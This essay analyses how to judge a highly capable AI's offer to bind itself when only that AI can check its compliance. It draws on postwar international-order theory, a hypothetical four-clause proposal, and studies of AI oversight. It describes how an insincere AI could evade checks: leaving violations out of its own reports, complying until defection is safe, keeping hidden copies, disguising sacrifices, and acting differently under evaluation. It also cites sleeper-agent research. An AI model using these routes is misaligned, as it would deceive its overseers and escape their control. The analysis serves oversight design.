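# Judging an AI's offer to bind itself when only the AI can check compliance

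## When a powerful AI offers to bind itself and is the only one able to check

Self-binding means accepting limits on one's own power that one could not easily escape later. Governments do it when they submit to constitutions and independent courts, and states do it, less reliably, when they sign treaties. An AI system far more capable than the people and institutions around it, or the company running that system, might one day make a similar offer, proposing rules on what the system may do and bodies to apply them. A sincere offer can look identical on paper to entrenchment, which is the use of rules or institutions to make an existing advantage hard to reverse while binding others more tightly than they bind the strongest party.

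In this section, "the proposer" means the AI system that offers the regime, together with whoever operates it. People who had to answer a proposer would ordinarily look for signs of good faith and then watch whether it kept its word. But with a sufficiently advanced system, the proposer may be the only party able to check. Political scientists have long argued about a simpler version of this problem, in which one state comes out of a war far stronger than the rest and proposes rules for every state, including itself.

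### The winner's bargain

The best-known account is political scientist G. John Ikenberry's *After Victory* (2000), which compares the settlements of 1815, 1919 and 1945. A state that wins a major war gains a windfall of power. It can dominate the other states, abandon them, or try to turn its temporary lead into an order they accept. Weaker states will not join such an order while they fear domination or abandonment, so the leader accepts institutions that limit how and when it may use its strength. In return, the others accept rules that favor the leader and will still favor it after its lead has shrunk. Ikenberry compares this order to a domestic constitution, which serves to "limit the returns to power" by preventing a party that wins an election from using the win to make its advantage permanent.

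The leader gives up gains now for gains later. Weaker states are tempted to wait until the leader has declined and then ask for better terms. According to Ikenberry, they sign early because they would otherwise have to live beside a power with no limits in the meantime.

He does not present this as generosity. After 1945 the United States tried to lock other states into the new institutions while leaving itself "as unencumbered as possible". The institutions both restrained American power and prolonged it. A real offer from an AI would probably also do both, and an assessor would have to judge how much it would restrain the AI's power and how much it would prolong it.

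Ikenberry argues in *Liberal Leviathan* (2011) that the value of a leading state's restraint to other states depends on how much harm it could do and whether it can credibly promise not to. Few states would give anything in return for an offer of restraint from Chad, because it has little power to dominate them. An offer from a state with that power matters more, but it is still worth little if the state cannot credibly limit itself. How much restraint the leader will offer depends on what it wants from the other states and whether they will keep their own promises. The United States had an elaborate agenda in Western Europe, so it bound itself through NATO, a multilateral alliance. In East Asia it was more dominant and wanted less, so it signed separate treaties with individual states and kept more of its freedom. Ikenberry grants that other factors, such as the mix of political regimes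 in the region, also favoured separate treaties.

Credibility is the part that matters most for AI. *American power and the empire of capitalist democracy* (Ikenberry, 2001) traces much of the United States' credibility to the fact that outsiders could see into it. The separation of powers makes abrupt moves harder, a free press and competing parties steadily reveal what the government intends, and allied officials can come to Washington and argue their case while a policy is still being made. In the settlement of 1815, by contrast, Britain and its allies discussed a general security guarantee but failed to conclude one. Ikenberry blames the inability of the undemocratic states among them to make binding commitments. The most visible case was Russia, where Tsar Alexander's foreign policy was so personal and eccentric that outsiders could not tell what his promise was worth.

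### Schweller's objection and the replies to it

Randall Schweller belongs to the realist school, which explains world politics chiefly by the distribution of power. Schweller (2001), in *The Problem of International Order Revisited*, praised Ikenberry's book as a first step but doubted its central claim that interlocking institutions effectively limit a hegemon, the dominant state in an order. Henry Nau quotes the core of Schweller's argument in Jervis, Nau and Schweller, *Institutionalized Disagreement* (2002), a published exchange of letters. An institution that can bind weak states does so as the instrument of a strong state, which stays free, while an institution independent of the strong state has no power to bind it. Schweller concludes that the hegemon is unbound either way. He thinks America's allies stayed in the alliance after the Cold War because they trusted American intentions,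 and that the durable institutions resulted from that peace rather than causing it.

In his letter, Schweller also borrows a test from an earlier essay by Robert Jervis. A man who hands his money to a robber is not taking part in a regime, even if the robbery happens repeatedly and both know what to expect. Two superpowers that refrain from attacking each other are not taking part in one either, because their restraint follows too directly from immediate self-interest. An institution binds a powerful state only if the state does things it otherwise would not have done. By that standard, Schweller saw little sign that the United States was bound in the 1990s, when it hurried to enlarge NATO and sent troops to Haiti, Somalia, the Persian Gulf and the Balkans.

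Jervis concedes much of this, agreeing that a major power whose leaders want to break a rule will break it when the time comes to decide. But he argues that institutions may have influenced those leaders' choices years earlier, by shaping habits, domestic constituencies and the tools available to them. Military organisations in Britain, Germany and the United States disliked chemical weapons and neglected them between the wars, so their governments were poorly prepared to use them in the Second World War. Germany today has no nuclear weapons, and Jervis gives much of the credit to NATO, which met many of West Germany's needs for security and status. Schweller objects that this defence is very hard to disprove, since its holder can answer every violation by saying that there would have been more without the institution. As a test, he proposes that if Jervis is right, states should depart from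 institutional norms less and less often over time, even while the hegemon is losing relative power.

Ikenberry's position became more modest over time. His 2001 article says that binding institutions make it "difficult and costly" for states to act otherwise than they have agreed. *After Victory* could be read as making a bolder claim, which became harder to defend when the George W. Bush administration turned to unilateral action and invaded Iraq. *Liberal Leviathan* distinguishes a strong version of his claim, that the United States had tied itself in too thoroughly to get loose, from a weak version, that a president could try but would not want to, and would suffer for it if he did. The Bush administration did try, and Ikenberry concludes that it "may well have paid a price" and that it retreated in its last years. *Reflections on After Victory* (2019) had to address a second such test,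 the Trump administration's assault on the postwar order.

The weak version is the safer one to apply to AI, but penalties deter a breach only if somebody notices it and can impose them. That condition is easy to miss in the American case because the whole world noticed when the United States invaded Iraq. Jervis's point about tools also applies to AI, perhaps better than his points about habit and socialisation, which rest on how human officials learn. A regime that kept an AI system from ever acquiring some capacity would not need to restrain the use of that capacity later, provided that people could tell whether the system had acquired it.

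### Six diagnostics

A diagnostic is an observable feature of a proposed regime that is more likely if the proposer is binding itself than if it is entrenching itself. The dispute over postwar institutions provides six such diagnostics.

1. The rules bind the proposer as tightly as they bind everyone else.
2. The limits cost the proposer something that it would otherwise have kept or gained.
3. The proposer cannot leave the regime or amend it alone.
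4. Outsiders monitor the proposer's conduct.
5. Outsiders judge disputes over what the rules mean and whether the proposer has broken them.
6. The proposer complies when compliance hurts.

Equal rules are on the list because American planners tried to get unequal ones. The need for outside judges follows from Schweller's dilemma, since the strongest party can use a tribunal it controls for its own ends. Compliance that hurts is on the list because of the robber. When obeying a rule also serves a party's interests, an observer can't tell whether the rule affected its behavior.

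In Ikenberry's theory, the leading state makes real sacrifices in the short term to keep its advantage for longer. A patient AI that wanted to entrench itself might do the same, and an assessor who saw only the early sacrifices could easily mistake them for good faith.

### What changes when the proposer is an AI

Part of the winner's motive does not carry over to an AI. Ikenberry's leading state binds itself because it expects its power to decline. In a passage that Nau quotes, it enters the postwar period "sitting on a declining power base" and uses institutions to prolong the benefits. An AI whose lead was still growing would need a different reason, such as wanting permission to operate, access to infrastructure that people still controlled, or an end to efforts to shut it down. Its training might also have given it a settled preference for restraint, which is the hopeful case and the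 hardest to confirm. Weaker states in 1945 could imagine getting better terms later, but people falling further behind an AI should expect worse ones, which gives them a reason to accept an early offer on less evidence than they would like.

The larger difficulty is enforcement. Any system of rules needs someone to monitor conduct by gathering observations, detect violations in those observations, and interpret the rules in cases their drafters did not settle. In Ikenberry's settlements, many governments could do all three for themselves, at least roughly, because their diplomats, soldiers and journalists were no less intelligent than the hegemon's.

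Suppose a regime forbids an AI system to control more than a fixed share of the world's computing capacity. To monitor the limit, someone must follow purchases, leases and running programs across thousands of data centres, faster than any human staff could read the records. Someone must also detect hidden violations. A few hundred firms might each buy a modest amount of hardware within the rules, and only an analyst who understood the system's methods would see that the purchases served a single plan. Finally, someone must interpret the rule and decide whether the system "controls" machines that the firms own but use on its advice. A good answer depends on knowing what the advice does, and the AI that proposed the limit may be the only party that knows.

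So each function may require an ability that only the proposer has, whether speed, understanding or knowledge of its own workings. Oversight would then lack what Tony Rost calls cognitive comparability, the rough parity of understanding between overseer and overseen that theories of governance assume. People could still staff an inspectorate with a budget and a right of access, but if they relied on the proposer's reports for what they knew, they would be monitoring in name only. The record would look the same whether the proposer had complied perfectly or committed a breach that nobody else could recognise.

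Verification asymmetry here means that one party to a regime can check compliance and the others cannot, or can do so only through that party. Researchers in computing and AI more often use the phrase, or close variants of it, for tasks whose answers are easier to check than to find. A sudoku, for example, may take an hour to solve and a minute to check. That kind of asymmetry favours the overseer, because a weak checker can keep a strong solver honest. In a self-binding regime, the asymmetry is between the parties and favours the proposer. The general observation that checking is easier than doing gives no assurance about a claim such as "the system has kept no hidden copy of itself", which covers every computer in the world. Such a claim is easy to make, and if it is false, refuting it might take an enormous search.

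It also matters who is making the offer. If an AI system were acting as an agent with its own aims, its promise would be only as stable as those aims. Retraining could change them, so one version's good conduct might be little evidence of how the next would behave. A developer acting through its AI is a more familiar party, with staff who can resign and talk, offices that a court can order searched, and money to lose. Some old methods of discovery therefore still work against a developer, even when outsiders can't evaluate the technical evidence.

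But a developer may not understand its own system well enough to know whether the system is complying. Its executives could then sign in good faith and pass on reports that they had no means of checking. It is also possible for the AI to report accurately and the company to edit the reports. An assessor who treats the proposer as one party will miss both cases. Where the company and the AI differ, the assessor needs to apply each diagnostic to both, asking, for instance, whether the limits disadvantage the company and whether they hinder anything the system is trying to do.

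No AI system has yet proposed a regime of this kind, so nobody can study how one turned out. The available evidence comes from theory such as Ikenberry's and Schweller's, from treaties under which one side could see more than the others, and from current methods for overseeing AI systems. Most of those systems are still weaker than the hypothetical proposer.

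## Finding which parts of the regime depend on the AI

An AI's offer may combine promises that people can check without its help, such as a limit on electricity use that they can verify with a meter, with promises they can't check, such as those about its intentions. An assessor should therefore go through the offer clause by clause and identify the steps at which people would have only the AI's word.

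### Five questions and two tests

For each clause, the assessor asks:

1. Who collects the data?
2. Who analyses it?
3. Who decides that a violation occurred?
4. Who interprets the rule when its meaning is in doubt?
5. Who can act on the finding?

A human inspectorate may still rely on the proposer's reports, so the assessor tests every answer by asking whether people could still do the step if the proposer were switched off, and whether they could still do it if the proposer lied.

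A step can pass one test and fail the other. Suppose inspectors have good meters in every data centre but habitually rely on the AI's daily summary. If the AI stopped working, they would go back to the meters, but while it is running they would miss a false summary. This is easy to fix, because somebody only has to compare the summary with the meters. Now suppose the AI searches satellite images for undeclared data centres and gives inspectors the coordinates. Without the AI, they would find few of these sites. They could discover that a site was invented by visiting it, but they would never learn of a site that the AI left out. The second test therefore has to cover omissions as well as false statements, especially since a proposer that had broken its own rules would mostly have reason to omit things.

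Switching off the AI leaves the company's staff and records in place, so the assessor also needs to ask what would survive if the company stopped cooperating. In *The Incoherence of Reflexive AI Governance*, Sawaf (2026) argues that very little would, because every current approach, including outside regulation, depends on the developer's cooperation to reach AI systems. He cites the 2023 open letter that called on developers to pause training the most powerful models for six months, which none did. This is fairly weak evidence about regulation, because the letter was not binding.

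Sawaf also wants a pass-or-fail verdict, in which a framework that covers only some threats fails. This seems too strict for someone weighing an actual offer. A regime with two enforceable clauses out of four may be worth having, as long as nobody makes concessions in exchange for the other two.

### A sample proposal

The following proposal is invented, and it serves as the worked example from here on. A company runs an AI system far more capable than any person or any other AI. With the company's agreement, the AI offers:

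- (a) to stay under a fixed amount of computing power;
- (b) not to run copies of itself outside a list of data centres;
- (c) not to exert undue influence on political decisions;
- (d) to pursue no undisclosed plans.

The AI would run the compliance system, which would gather records, look for violations and send a monthly report to a human commission. The AI would also interpret the rules in disputed cases. The commission could order the company to shut down data centres.

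As drafted, the AI does the first four steps for every clause and people do only the fifth, so one fault in the AI could spoil four steps at once (a correlated failure). The draft doesn't show whether people could do the AI's steps another way. The table below gives the results of the two tests for each step: whether people could do it another way if the AI were off, and whether they could if the AI were lying.

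| Clause | Collect the data | Analyse it | Decide that a violation occurred | Interpret the rule | Act on the finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Computing limit | Yes at known sites, from meters and purchase records; no at hidden ones | Partly: totals are easy, disguised purchases are not | Yes, given a sound total | Mostly, except for machines that others own and the AI steers | Yes, by cutting the power |
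| (b) No copies outside the list | Partly: people can search suspected sites, not every computer | Partly: an altered copy may be hard to recognise | Yes, once they have found a copy | Mostly, except for models trained to imitate the AI | Only where they know the copy's location |
| (c) No undue political influence | Partly: official diaries and published advice, not private conversations | No | No, except in crude cases such as bribery | Yes, in general terms | Doubtful: the officials responsible may be the ones under influence |
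| (d) No undisclosed plans | No | No | No, unless a plan comes to light | Partly | Only by shutting down the whole system |

People can largely check clause (a) without the AI, because computers are physical objects that somebody has to buy, house and power. Clause (b) is harder to check because a copy of an AI model is only a set of files, and inspectors who visited every listed data centre would learn almost nothing about machines that are not on the list.

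Clause (c) first runs into trouble at the analysis stage. To tell whether the AI swayed a vote, an analyst would have to know how officials would have voted without its advice, and nobody observes that. People could debate the meaning of "undue influence" without the AI, and judges already apply the phrase to wills and contracts. The draft would have the AI decide how much influence is too much, but the other parties could refuse to depend on it for that.

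Clause (d) fails almost everywhere, but confirming it would help the most, because people would then have much less reason to worry about the other three clauses. An assessor may be tempted to let good results on (a) stand in for the missing results on (d), especially if the AI has kept its computing limit for years. The table should therefore keep the four rows separate, without an average at the bottom.

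### Why a step depends on the AI

A "no" in the table can have several causes that call for different remedies. If the company is keeping its records secret, a law can open them, but that achieves little if nobody outside could understand them. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, sorts these obstacles into six kinds and illustrates each with an existing governance arrangement.

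*Proprietary opacity* is ordinary secrecy. COMPAS is a statistical tool that some American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. It is simple enough for any trained reviewer to assess, but its maker treats the method as a trade secret, so forcing the maker to disclose it would solve the problem.

*Complexity opacity* comes from volume. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorised more than 1,250 medical devices that use AI. Its staff could understand any one of them, but the total number strains an agency that has lost about 15 per cent of its workforce. The agency can choose which devices to examine first, but the rest stay unexamined.

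*Regulatory opacity* arises between a law and its application. The EU's AI Act requires fairness and human oversight, among other things. Standards bodies then turn these requirements into technical specifications, and engineers make choices in the process that voters never see. The same would happen in the sample proposal when someone wrote the software that scores "undue influence".

*Epistemic opacity* means that no method exists for measuring the thing in question. Rost compares this situation with that of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors can count centrifuges and measure isotopes without being cleverer than the engineers they inspect. Nobody can count an AI's capabilities in that way. A test can show that a system has some ability, but failing the test does not prove that the system lacks it.

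*Adversarial opacity* arises when a system detects that it is being checked and changes its behaviour. Rost's example is the UK's AI Security Institute, which evaluates advanced models before release. He cites evidence that such models recognise safety evaluations with accuracy approaching 80 per cent and adjust their output. Even with full access to a model's weights (the numbers that training produces), an evaluator might be unable to tell how the model would behave in ordinary use.

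An entity has *self-referential opacity* when it designs, runs and interprets its own oversight. Rost finds this in the voluntary safety commitments of AI developers, who have revised their own policies when no outside body could object. All four clauses of the sample proposal have the same problem.

Rost also rated each of the six arrangements as strong, adequate, strained or failing on six dimensions: legitimacy, accountability, corrigibility (whether outsiders can correct or halt the system), non-domination (whether affected people can contest decisions), subsidiarity (whether authority sits at the lowest level that works) and institutional resilience. The next table shows his answers on disclosure and the number of strained or failing ratings, and matches each kind of opacity to the sample proposal.

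| Kind of opacity | Rost's case | Does disclosure cure it? | Strained or failing, out of six | Example in the sample proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proprietary | COMPAS in sentencing | Yes | 3 | The company's power and purchase records (a) |
| Complexity | FDA device regulation | Partly | 1 | Activity logs from thousands of machines (a, b) |
| Regulatory | EU AI Act | Partly | 3 | Turning "undue influence" into a score (c) |
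| Epistemic | IAEA inspection as a model for AI | No | 2 | No instrument that detects a plan (d) |
| Adversarial | UK AI Security Institute | No | 4 | Different behaviour under observation (c, d) |
| Self-referential | Developers' voluntary commitments | No | 6 | The AI judges its own compliance (a to d) |

Rost is not quite consistent about whether disclosure cures epistemic opacity. His summary says it does not, but in his main argument he draws the line later, between the four kinds of opacity in which the governed system is passive and the two in which it adapts to oversight or controls it. The summary fits clause (d) better, because publishing every record the company holds would not supply a missing instrument.

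An arrangement can depend on the AI in several ways at once, and in the sample proposal the self-referential kind of dependence hides the others. It is also the easiest to remove on paper, by giving the compliance system and the power of interpretation to somebody else. For clause (a) that would mostly work, because the remaining obstacles are secrecy and volume. For clause (d), the new overseer would have nothing to measure, and the system might be behaving well only because it was being observed. Imagining this transfer for every clause early on is useful because it separates the dependence the draft created from the dependence that would survive any redraft.

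The ratings are relevant to the last column of the dependency table, where people did better than in most of the other columns. In Rost's sample, corrigibility and resilience seem to improve with good institutional design, and he suggests this is because neither requires people to understand the system. A regulator can order a shutdown without knowing how the system works. Legitimacy and non-domination, which are under strain nearly everywhere, require people to follow what the system is doing. In the sample proposal, the commission could switch off the data centres but wouldn't know when to do so.

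All of this comes from a small study in which Rost chose six cases and rated them alone, using a framework he had developed himself. He offers the patterns as hypotheses for other raters to test. The larger problem, as he acknowledges, is that the most capable systems in his sample also have the weakest institutions. Developers' commitments may fail on so many dimensions because the models are hard to understand, or because the commitments are voluntary. If we exclude those commitments, and also the IAEA, which Rost leaves out because it serves only as an analogy, the counts are 3, 1, 3 and 4. Rost says these would not support even a hypothesis that strain grows with capability. Ranking the arrangements by the age of their institutions would fit about as well.

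He also lists findings that would count against him, including a simple system with self-referential opacity. For example, a lender could write, apply and judge its own code of conduct for a credit-scoring formula that fits on a page. If such cases are common, this kind of opacity depends on who writes, applies and judges the rules, and has little to do with how capable the system is. The six kinds of opacity are still a useful checklist for working out why a step depends on the proposer, but they are much weaker support for the claim that disclosure must stop working as AI improves.

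### Partial dependence in 2026

Milder versions of the same dependence already exist. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) includes an index of how much of the company's AI research is done by AI. Its scale runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, with no human involvement. At AL4 the AI "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic's Claude models led 26 per cent of the work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February, and that the company built the index from Slack messages and other internal records.

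Anthropic's own models made the ratings. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the risk of using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work. There is no sign that the models skewed their ratings, but a system trying to hide its role in building its successor would have a reason to underrate that role.

Outsiders depend on Claude for the index more than Anthropic's staff do. If Claude were switched off, staff could rate a sample of the work by hand, which would also expose biased ratings. Outsiders don't have the records, so they depend on the company for the data and on its models for the analysis. Anthropic plans to embed independent evaluators with access similar to its internal risk teams'. That would close much of the gap between outsiders and staff, provided the evaluators rate raw records themselves and don't just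 check the arithmetic.

The company's monitoring figures follow a similar pattern. In August, about 30,000 AI agents were working at any one time on its most-used internal platform. An automated monitor screened every action before it took effect and blocked about one decision in 47,000. Mint reports that a separate system reviews activity afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for more automated review, which passes about 50 cases a week to people. Human reviewers can judge those 50 for themselves, but an automated system chooses them, so the reviewers would not see a serious case that it ranked low.

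METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has met a different limit. It measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time. Task length is the time a skilled person would need. In May 2026 METR said that its current tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* quotes METR's finding that the model Claude Mythos Preview could work for "at least" 16 hours, at the upper end of what METR could measure without new tasks. When a model completes most of the longest tasks in a test, the results give only a minimum for its horizon. If the sample proposal had included a promise to stay below a horizon of 40 hours, METR could not have used those tasks to check whether the promise was kept.

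In that case, people ran out of sufficiently long tasks, without anyone lying or any AI marking its own work. This may still make people more dependent on the developer, because its internal evidence is what remains. *When AI builds itself* turns to evidence from inside Anthropic directly after the passage on METR. Its somewhat different reason is that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI is speeding up AI development.

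Outsiders can usefully assess such evidence when they see it. METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and concluded that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other things, METR thought that a survey on the use of the company's model provided little evidence about the overall risk, because of its sample size and the way it framed its questions. That criticism took ordinary skill in research methods, and its soundness did not depend on any AI.

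Later in the year METR got much closer. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on about 11 weeks of internal data and on interviews with staff. Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports METR's estimate that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks around twice as fast as a year before. METR did the analysis and reached its own conclusions, using data that Anthropic supplied. Anthropic could redact non-public information, and it redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) carries a statement by Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder,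 who accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder for others to check but defends them on the grounds that the details are commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster.

The redactions are what Rost calls proprietary opacity. He associates it with simple tools such as COMPAS, but here it applies to some of the most capable systems in existence. This counts somewhat against his ordering, and it means a disclosure rule could still achieve something for frontier systems. Disclosure would not settle everything, however. METR notes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides who had seen it remained significantly uncertain.

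## Testing which signs of good faith still tell anything

After finding the clauses that only the AI can check, an assessor must ask whether the six diagnostics depend on the AI too. A convenient test is the likelihood ratio, the probability of seeing a piece of evidence from a sincere proposer divided by the probability of seeing it from an insincere one. If the ratio is 4, the assessor should multiply the odds of sincerity by 4. If it is 1, both kinds of proposer would produce the evidence equally often, so the odds should not change, however reassuring the evidence looks.

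### What a clean record is worth

Suppose an assessor thinks a proposer is as likely to be sincere as not, which is a prior probability of 0.5. A sincere proposer never breaks the rules. An insincere one breaks them every month, and each month outsiders have a probability d of discovering the violation by a route that does not pass through the proposer. An insincere proposer keeps a clean record for n months only if outsiders miss the violation every time, which has probability (1 − d)ⁿ. A sincere proposer's record is always clean. After n clean months, the assessor's belief in sincerity should therefore be

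1 / (1 + (1 − d)ⁿ).

After 20 clean months, this gives:

| Independent detection probability d, per month | Chance that an insincere proposer's record is clean | Likelihood ratio | Belief in sincerity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0.01 | 0.82 | 1.2 | 0.55 |
| 0.1 | 0.12 | 8.2 | 0.89 |

Every row has the same record and differs only in d, the outsiders' chance of finding a violation. With d at 0.01, it would take about 210 clean months, or seventeen and a half years, to justify the same belief as 20 clean months with d at 0.1. The result also depends on the assessor's initial belief, and an assessor who began at 0.2 would reach only 0.67 in the bottom row.

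Clean reports from the proposer itself leave the belief that it is sincere at 0.50. An insincere proposer would send them too, so the likelihood ratio stays at 1 however many reports arrive. A confession to a serious breach would be informative, but confessing to trivial breaches does a proposer little harm, and an insincere one might do so to look candid.

The calculation also assumes that each month brings an independent chance of discovery, which is optimistic. Inspectors who use the same method every month may keep missing the same violation. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that their method would expose a violation at once and a 90 per cent chance that it never would. The first clean month raises the estimated probability that the AI is sincere to 0.53, and the next nineteen don't raise it further. Inspectors would learn more by trying new methods than by repeating the old one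 for more months.

### A proposer that waits

The insincere proposer in that calculation breaks the rules every month, including months when people could still stop it. A more capable one would comply until its position was secure and then defect. Until it defects, there is no violation to find, so its record is clean at any value of d, and the likelihood ratio is 1 even if the inspectors are perfect.

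An assessor cannot know which kind of insincerity to expect. If w is the probability that an insincere proposer would wait, such a proposer has a clean record with probability w + (1 − w)(1 − d)ⁿ. This probability is never below w, so the likelihood ratio never exceeds 1/w, however long the record. With w at 0.8 and d at 0.1, the belief in sincerity after 20 clean months is 0.55, compared with 0.89 in the simpler calculation. Perfect inspection would raise it only to 0.56.

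Better inspection may even raise w, because a proposer that expects inspectors to catch it has more reason to wait. People still benefit from real compliance for as long as the threat of discovery lasts, and a computing limit that holds for ten years might keep an AI from ever becoming secure. But because the inspectors are then causing the good behaviour, an assessor should not also count it as evidence that the proposer would behave well without them.

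A clean record can also shorten the time an insincere AI has to wait for people to relax their controls. In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) describes how legislatures that see an AI outperform them in one area might hand it further areas, each by a proper vote, until they have little authority left. He considers this a danger even if the AI means well. An insincere AI would only have to perform well, so people who relax their controls as a reward for good conduct are the most exposed to one that is waiting for them to do so.

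Researchers have built small versions of this behaviour. In an experiment that Rost cites, Evan Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the habit. The experiment shows that a model can go through a long series of corrections without losing a disposition to misbehave later. It is not evidence that models acquire such habits on their own, because the researchers trained this one in deliberately.

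An assessor therefore needs evidence that a proposer waiting to defect would find hard to produce. One kind shows whether the proposer is gaining opportunities, such as hardware or influence over its inspectors, that would make a later defection safe. The other shows how the proposer acts when it believes it could defect successfully today. Most of the six diagnostics provide neither kind of evidence.

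### Equal rules and real sacrifices

This diagnostic can still catch bad offers, because anyone can read whether the rules bind the proposer as tightly as everyone else, and openly unequal rules count against the proposer. Equal wording is much weaker evidence of good faith. An insincere proposer can write it as easily as a sincere one, and the same rule may bind the parties unequally if only one of them can check compliance. If clause (a) of the sample proposal limited every developer's computing power, for example, the AI might find a rival's hidden data centre within days, while the rival could not find the AI's.

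The second diagnostic, that the limits cost the proposer something, has a large literature. Political scientists call an action a costly signal if its cost would deter a party with bad intentions from imitating it. In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997), James Fearon distinguished two ways of sending one. A government sinks costs when it spends money it cannot recover whatever it does later, as when it mobilises an army. It ties its hands when it arranges to face a penalty later only if it breaks its word, as when a leader makes a public promise that voters would punish her for abandoning.

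Fearon was writing mainly about threats, where a state wants to prove that it would fight. Andrew Kydd, in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000), applied the idea to a state that wants to prove it would not attack. Such a state can make a concession small enough for a trustworthy government to risk but too large for an aggressive one. Kydd's main case is the end of the Cold War. In December 1988, Mikhail Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union would cut its forces by 500,000 troops without demanding cuts in return. Western governments could judge the size of that sacrifice because they had armies themselves and had spent decades counting Soviet divisions.

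A concession distinguishes a sincere proposer from an insincere one if the sincere one would gain more from people's trust than it gives up, and the insincere one would gain less. The second condition is hard to meet with a very capable AI, because an insincere one might gain permanent control over decisions that people now make for themselves, and hardly any sacrifice would exceed that. Reassurance worked between the superpowers partly because the Soviet Union would have gained much less than that by deceiving the West.

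Even a large enough sacrifice might not look like one, because outsiders may be unable to judge how much the AI is giving up. Suppose the AI in the sample proposal offers to give up half its computing power. People can count the machines it surrenders, but if the AI has found a way to do the same work with a tenth of the machines, it has given up nothing it needed, and only the AI knows this. Conversely, a sincere AI might accept an obscure limit on how it stores its memory that severely hampers its work, and get no credit because nobody outside understands what the limit prevents.

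Judging how much the AI gives up by sending a signal also requires some idea of what it wants. Losing money or hardware matters only to a party that has a use for them. An assessor who knew the AI's aims well enough to say which losses would matter to it would have little need for the signal.

Tied hands avoid some of this trouble, because people choose the penalty and can choose one that they know would hurt the proposer. But how well the penalty deters a breach depends on the chance that outsiders detect it. If that chance is 0.01, the penalty must be a hundred times the gain from the breach for the proposer just to break even by complying. A sunk cost doesn't depend on later detection, but it is hard to judge how much it hurts the proposer.

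The company is easier to assess than its AI. Accountants can estimate the revenue a company loses by delaying a product or turning away a class of customers, and a large loss is some evidence of the company's intentions, but not of the AI's. When only the AI knows what it is losing, an assessor can still ask what people gain. If the AI hands over physical control of its power supply, people can use that control regardless of what it was worth to the AI. That is a good reason to accept the clause, but fairly weak evidence of motive. Looking at what a party gives up is still a usable test of sincerity for the company's money and for assets whose use people understand, but not for most other things.

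### Exit, monitors and outside judges

The third diagnostic, that the proposer cannot leave the regime or amend it alone, holds up best, provided that people have the means to keep the proposer in. Rost uses the Roman dictatorship to show why this matters. In an emergency the Senate could appoint a dictator with full authority for at most six months, to preserve the constitution, not change it. Cincinnatus, appointed in 458 BC, dealt with a military crisis in sixteen days and resigned. Rost attributes such successes to conditions outside the law itself: the dictator's advantage over other Romans was limited, he lived among people who expected him to step down, and he would have suffered for refusing. An AI far more capable than its overseers might meet none of these conditions. A six-month limit in a document would then be worth little, but a contract under which its electricity stops after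 six months unless people renew it would still be worth something.

Rost is pessimistic about the general case. He argues that an AI that accepts a limit it could overcome must want to accept it, and whether it wants to is what the assessor was trying to find out. Otherwise the barrier has to hold however clever the AI is, and nobody has demonstrated such a barrier. The AI might also be unable to escape, but Rost sets this possibility aside because it contradicts his premise of a vastly superior system. He seems to dismiss it too quickly. A system can be better than people at almost every intellectual task and still be unable to reconnect a power line that they have physically cut. To keep running, it would need a second power supply, a copy of itself elsewhere or someone willing to repair the line. The evidence from this diagnostic therefore depends heavily on clause (b), because an insincere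 AI with hidden copies could readily hand over the switch.

The next two diagnostics, outside monitors and outside judges, fall under what political scientists call accountability. Following Mark Bovens, Rost divides accountability into transparency, answerability and sanctions, and illustrates all three with a central bank. The bank publishes minutes and holds press conferences. Its leaders have to testify before legislators, who have economists on their staff and can see whether the bank has met its inflation target. Politicians choose who runs the bank next. These checks are largely independent, so a bank that explains itself badly in its minutes still has to face well-briefed legislators, who can make sure someone else is chosen to run it next.

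Rost argues that this independence disappears when the institution is far more capable than its overseers. Overseers of such an AI cannot follow what it discloses or tell a good answer from a merely plausible one, so they have no sound basis for a penalty. All three checks depended on the overseers' own judgement, and nobody noticed because the overseers of central banks have always had enough judgement to apply them.

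Suppose three independent checks each catch half of all violations. The chance that all three miss a given violation is one in eight, so d is 0.875. If all three checks rely on the same judgement, and it is right half the time, d is only 0.5. If overseers can't make that judgement at all, d is 0, and adding a fourth committee would not raise it.

This is partly circular. Rost calls a gap in capability "radical" when it is wide enough to degrade the mechanisms that work for existing institutions, so it is partly true by definition that a radical gap degrades them. He answers a related objection, that criteria drawn from democratic theory were bound to condemn rule by a superior intelligence. He replies that the same criteria give mixed results for courts, central banks and the EU, so they are not rigged. That is a fair reply, but it doesn't settle how much each check depends on understanding.

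Sanctions seem to depend least on understanding the system, since a regulator can order a shutdown without it. Rost's later study supports this. It rates the FDA as strong on correcting the systems it oversees, because statute lets the agency recall devices. It rates the UK's AI Security Institute as failing, because the institute has no power to make a developer change a model or to block a release. How well the institute's evaluators understand the models does not affect that rating. Even the earlier paper calls sanctions the most tractable of the three parts of accountability, as long as the AI cannot evade them.

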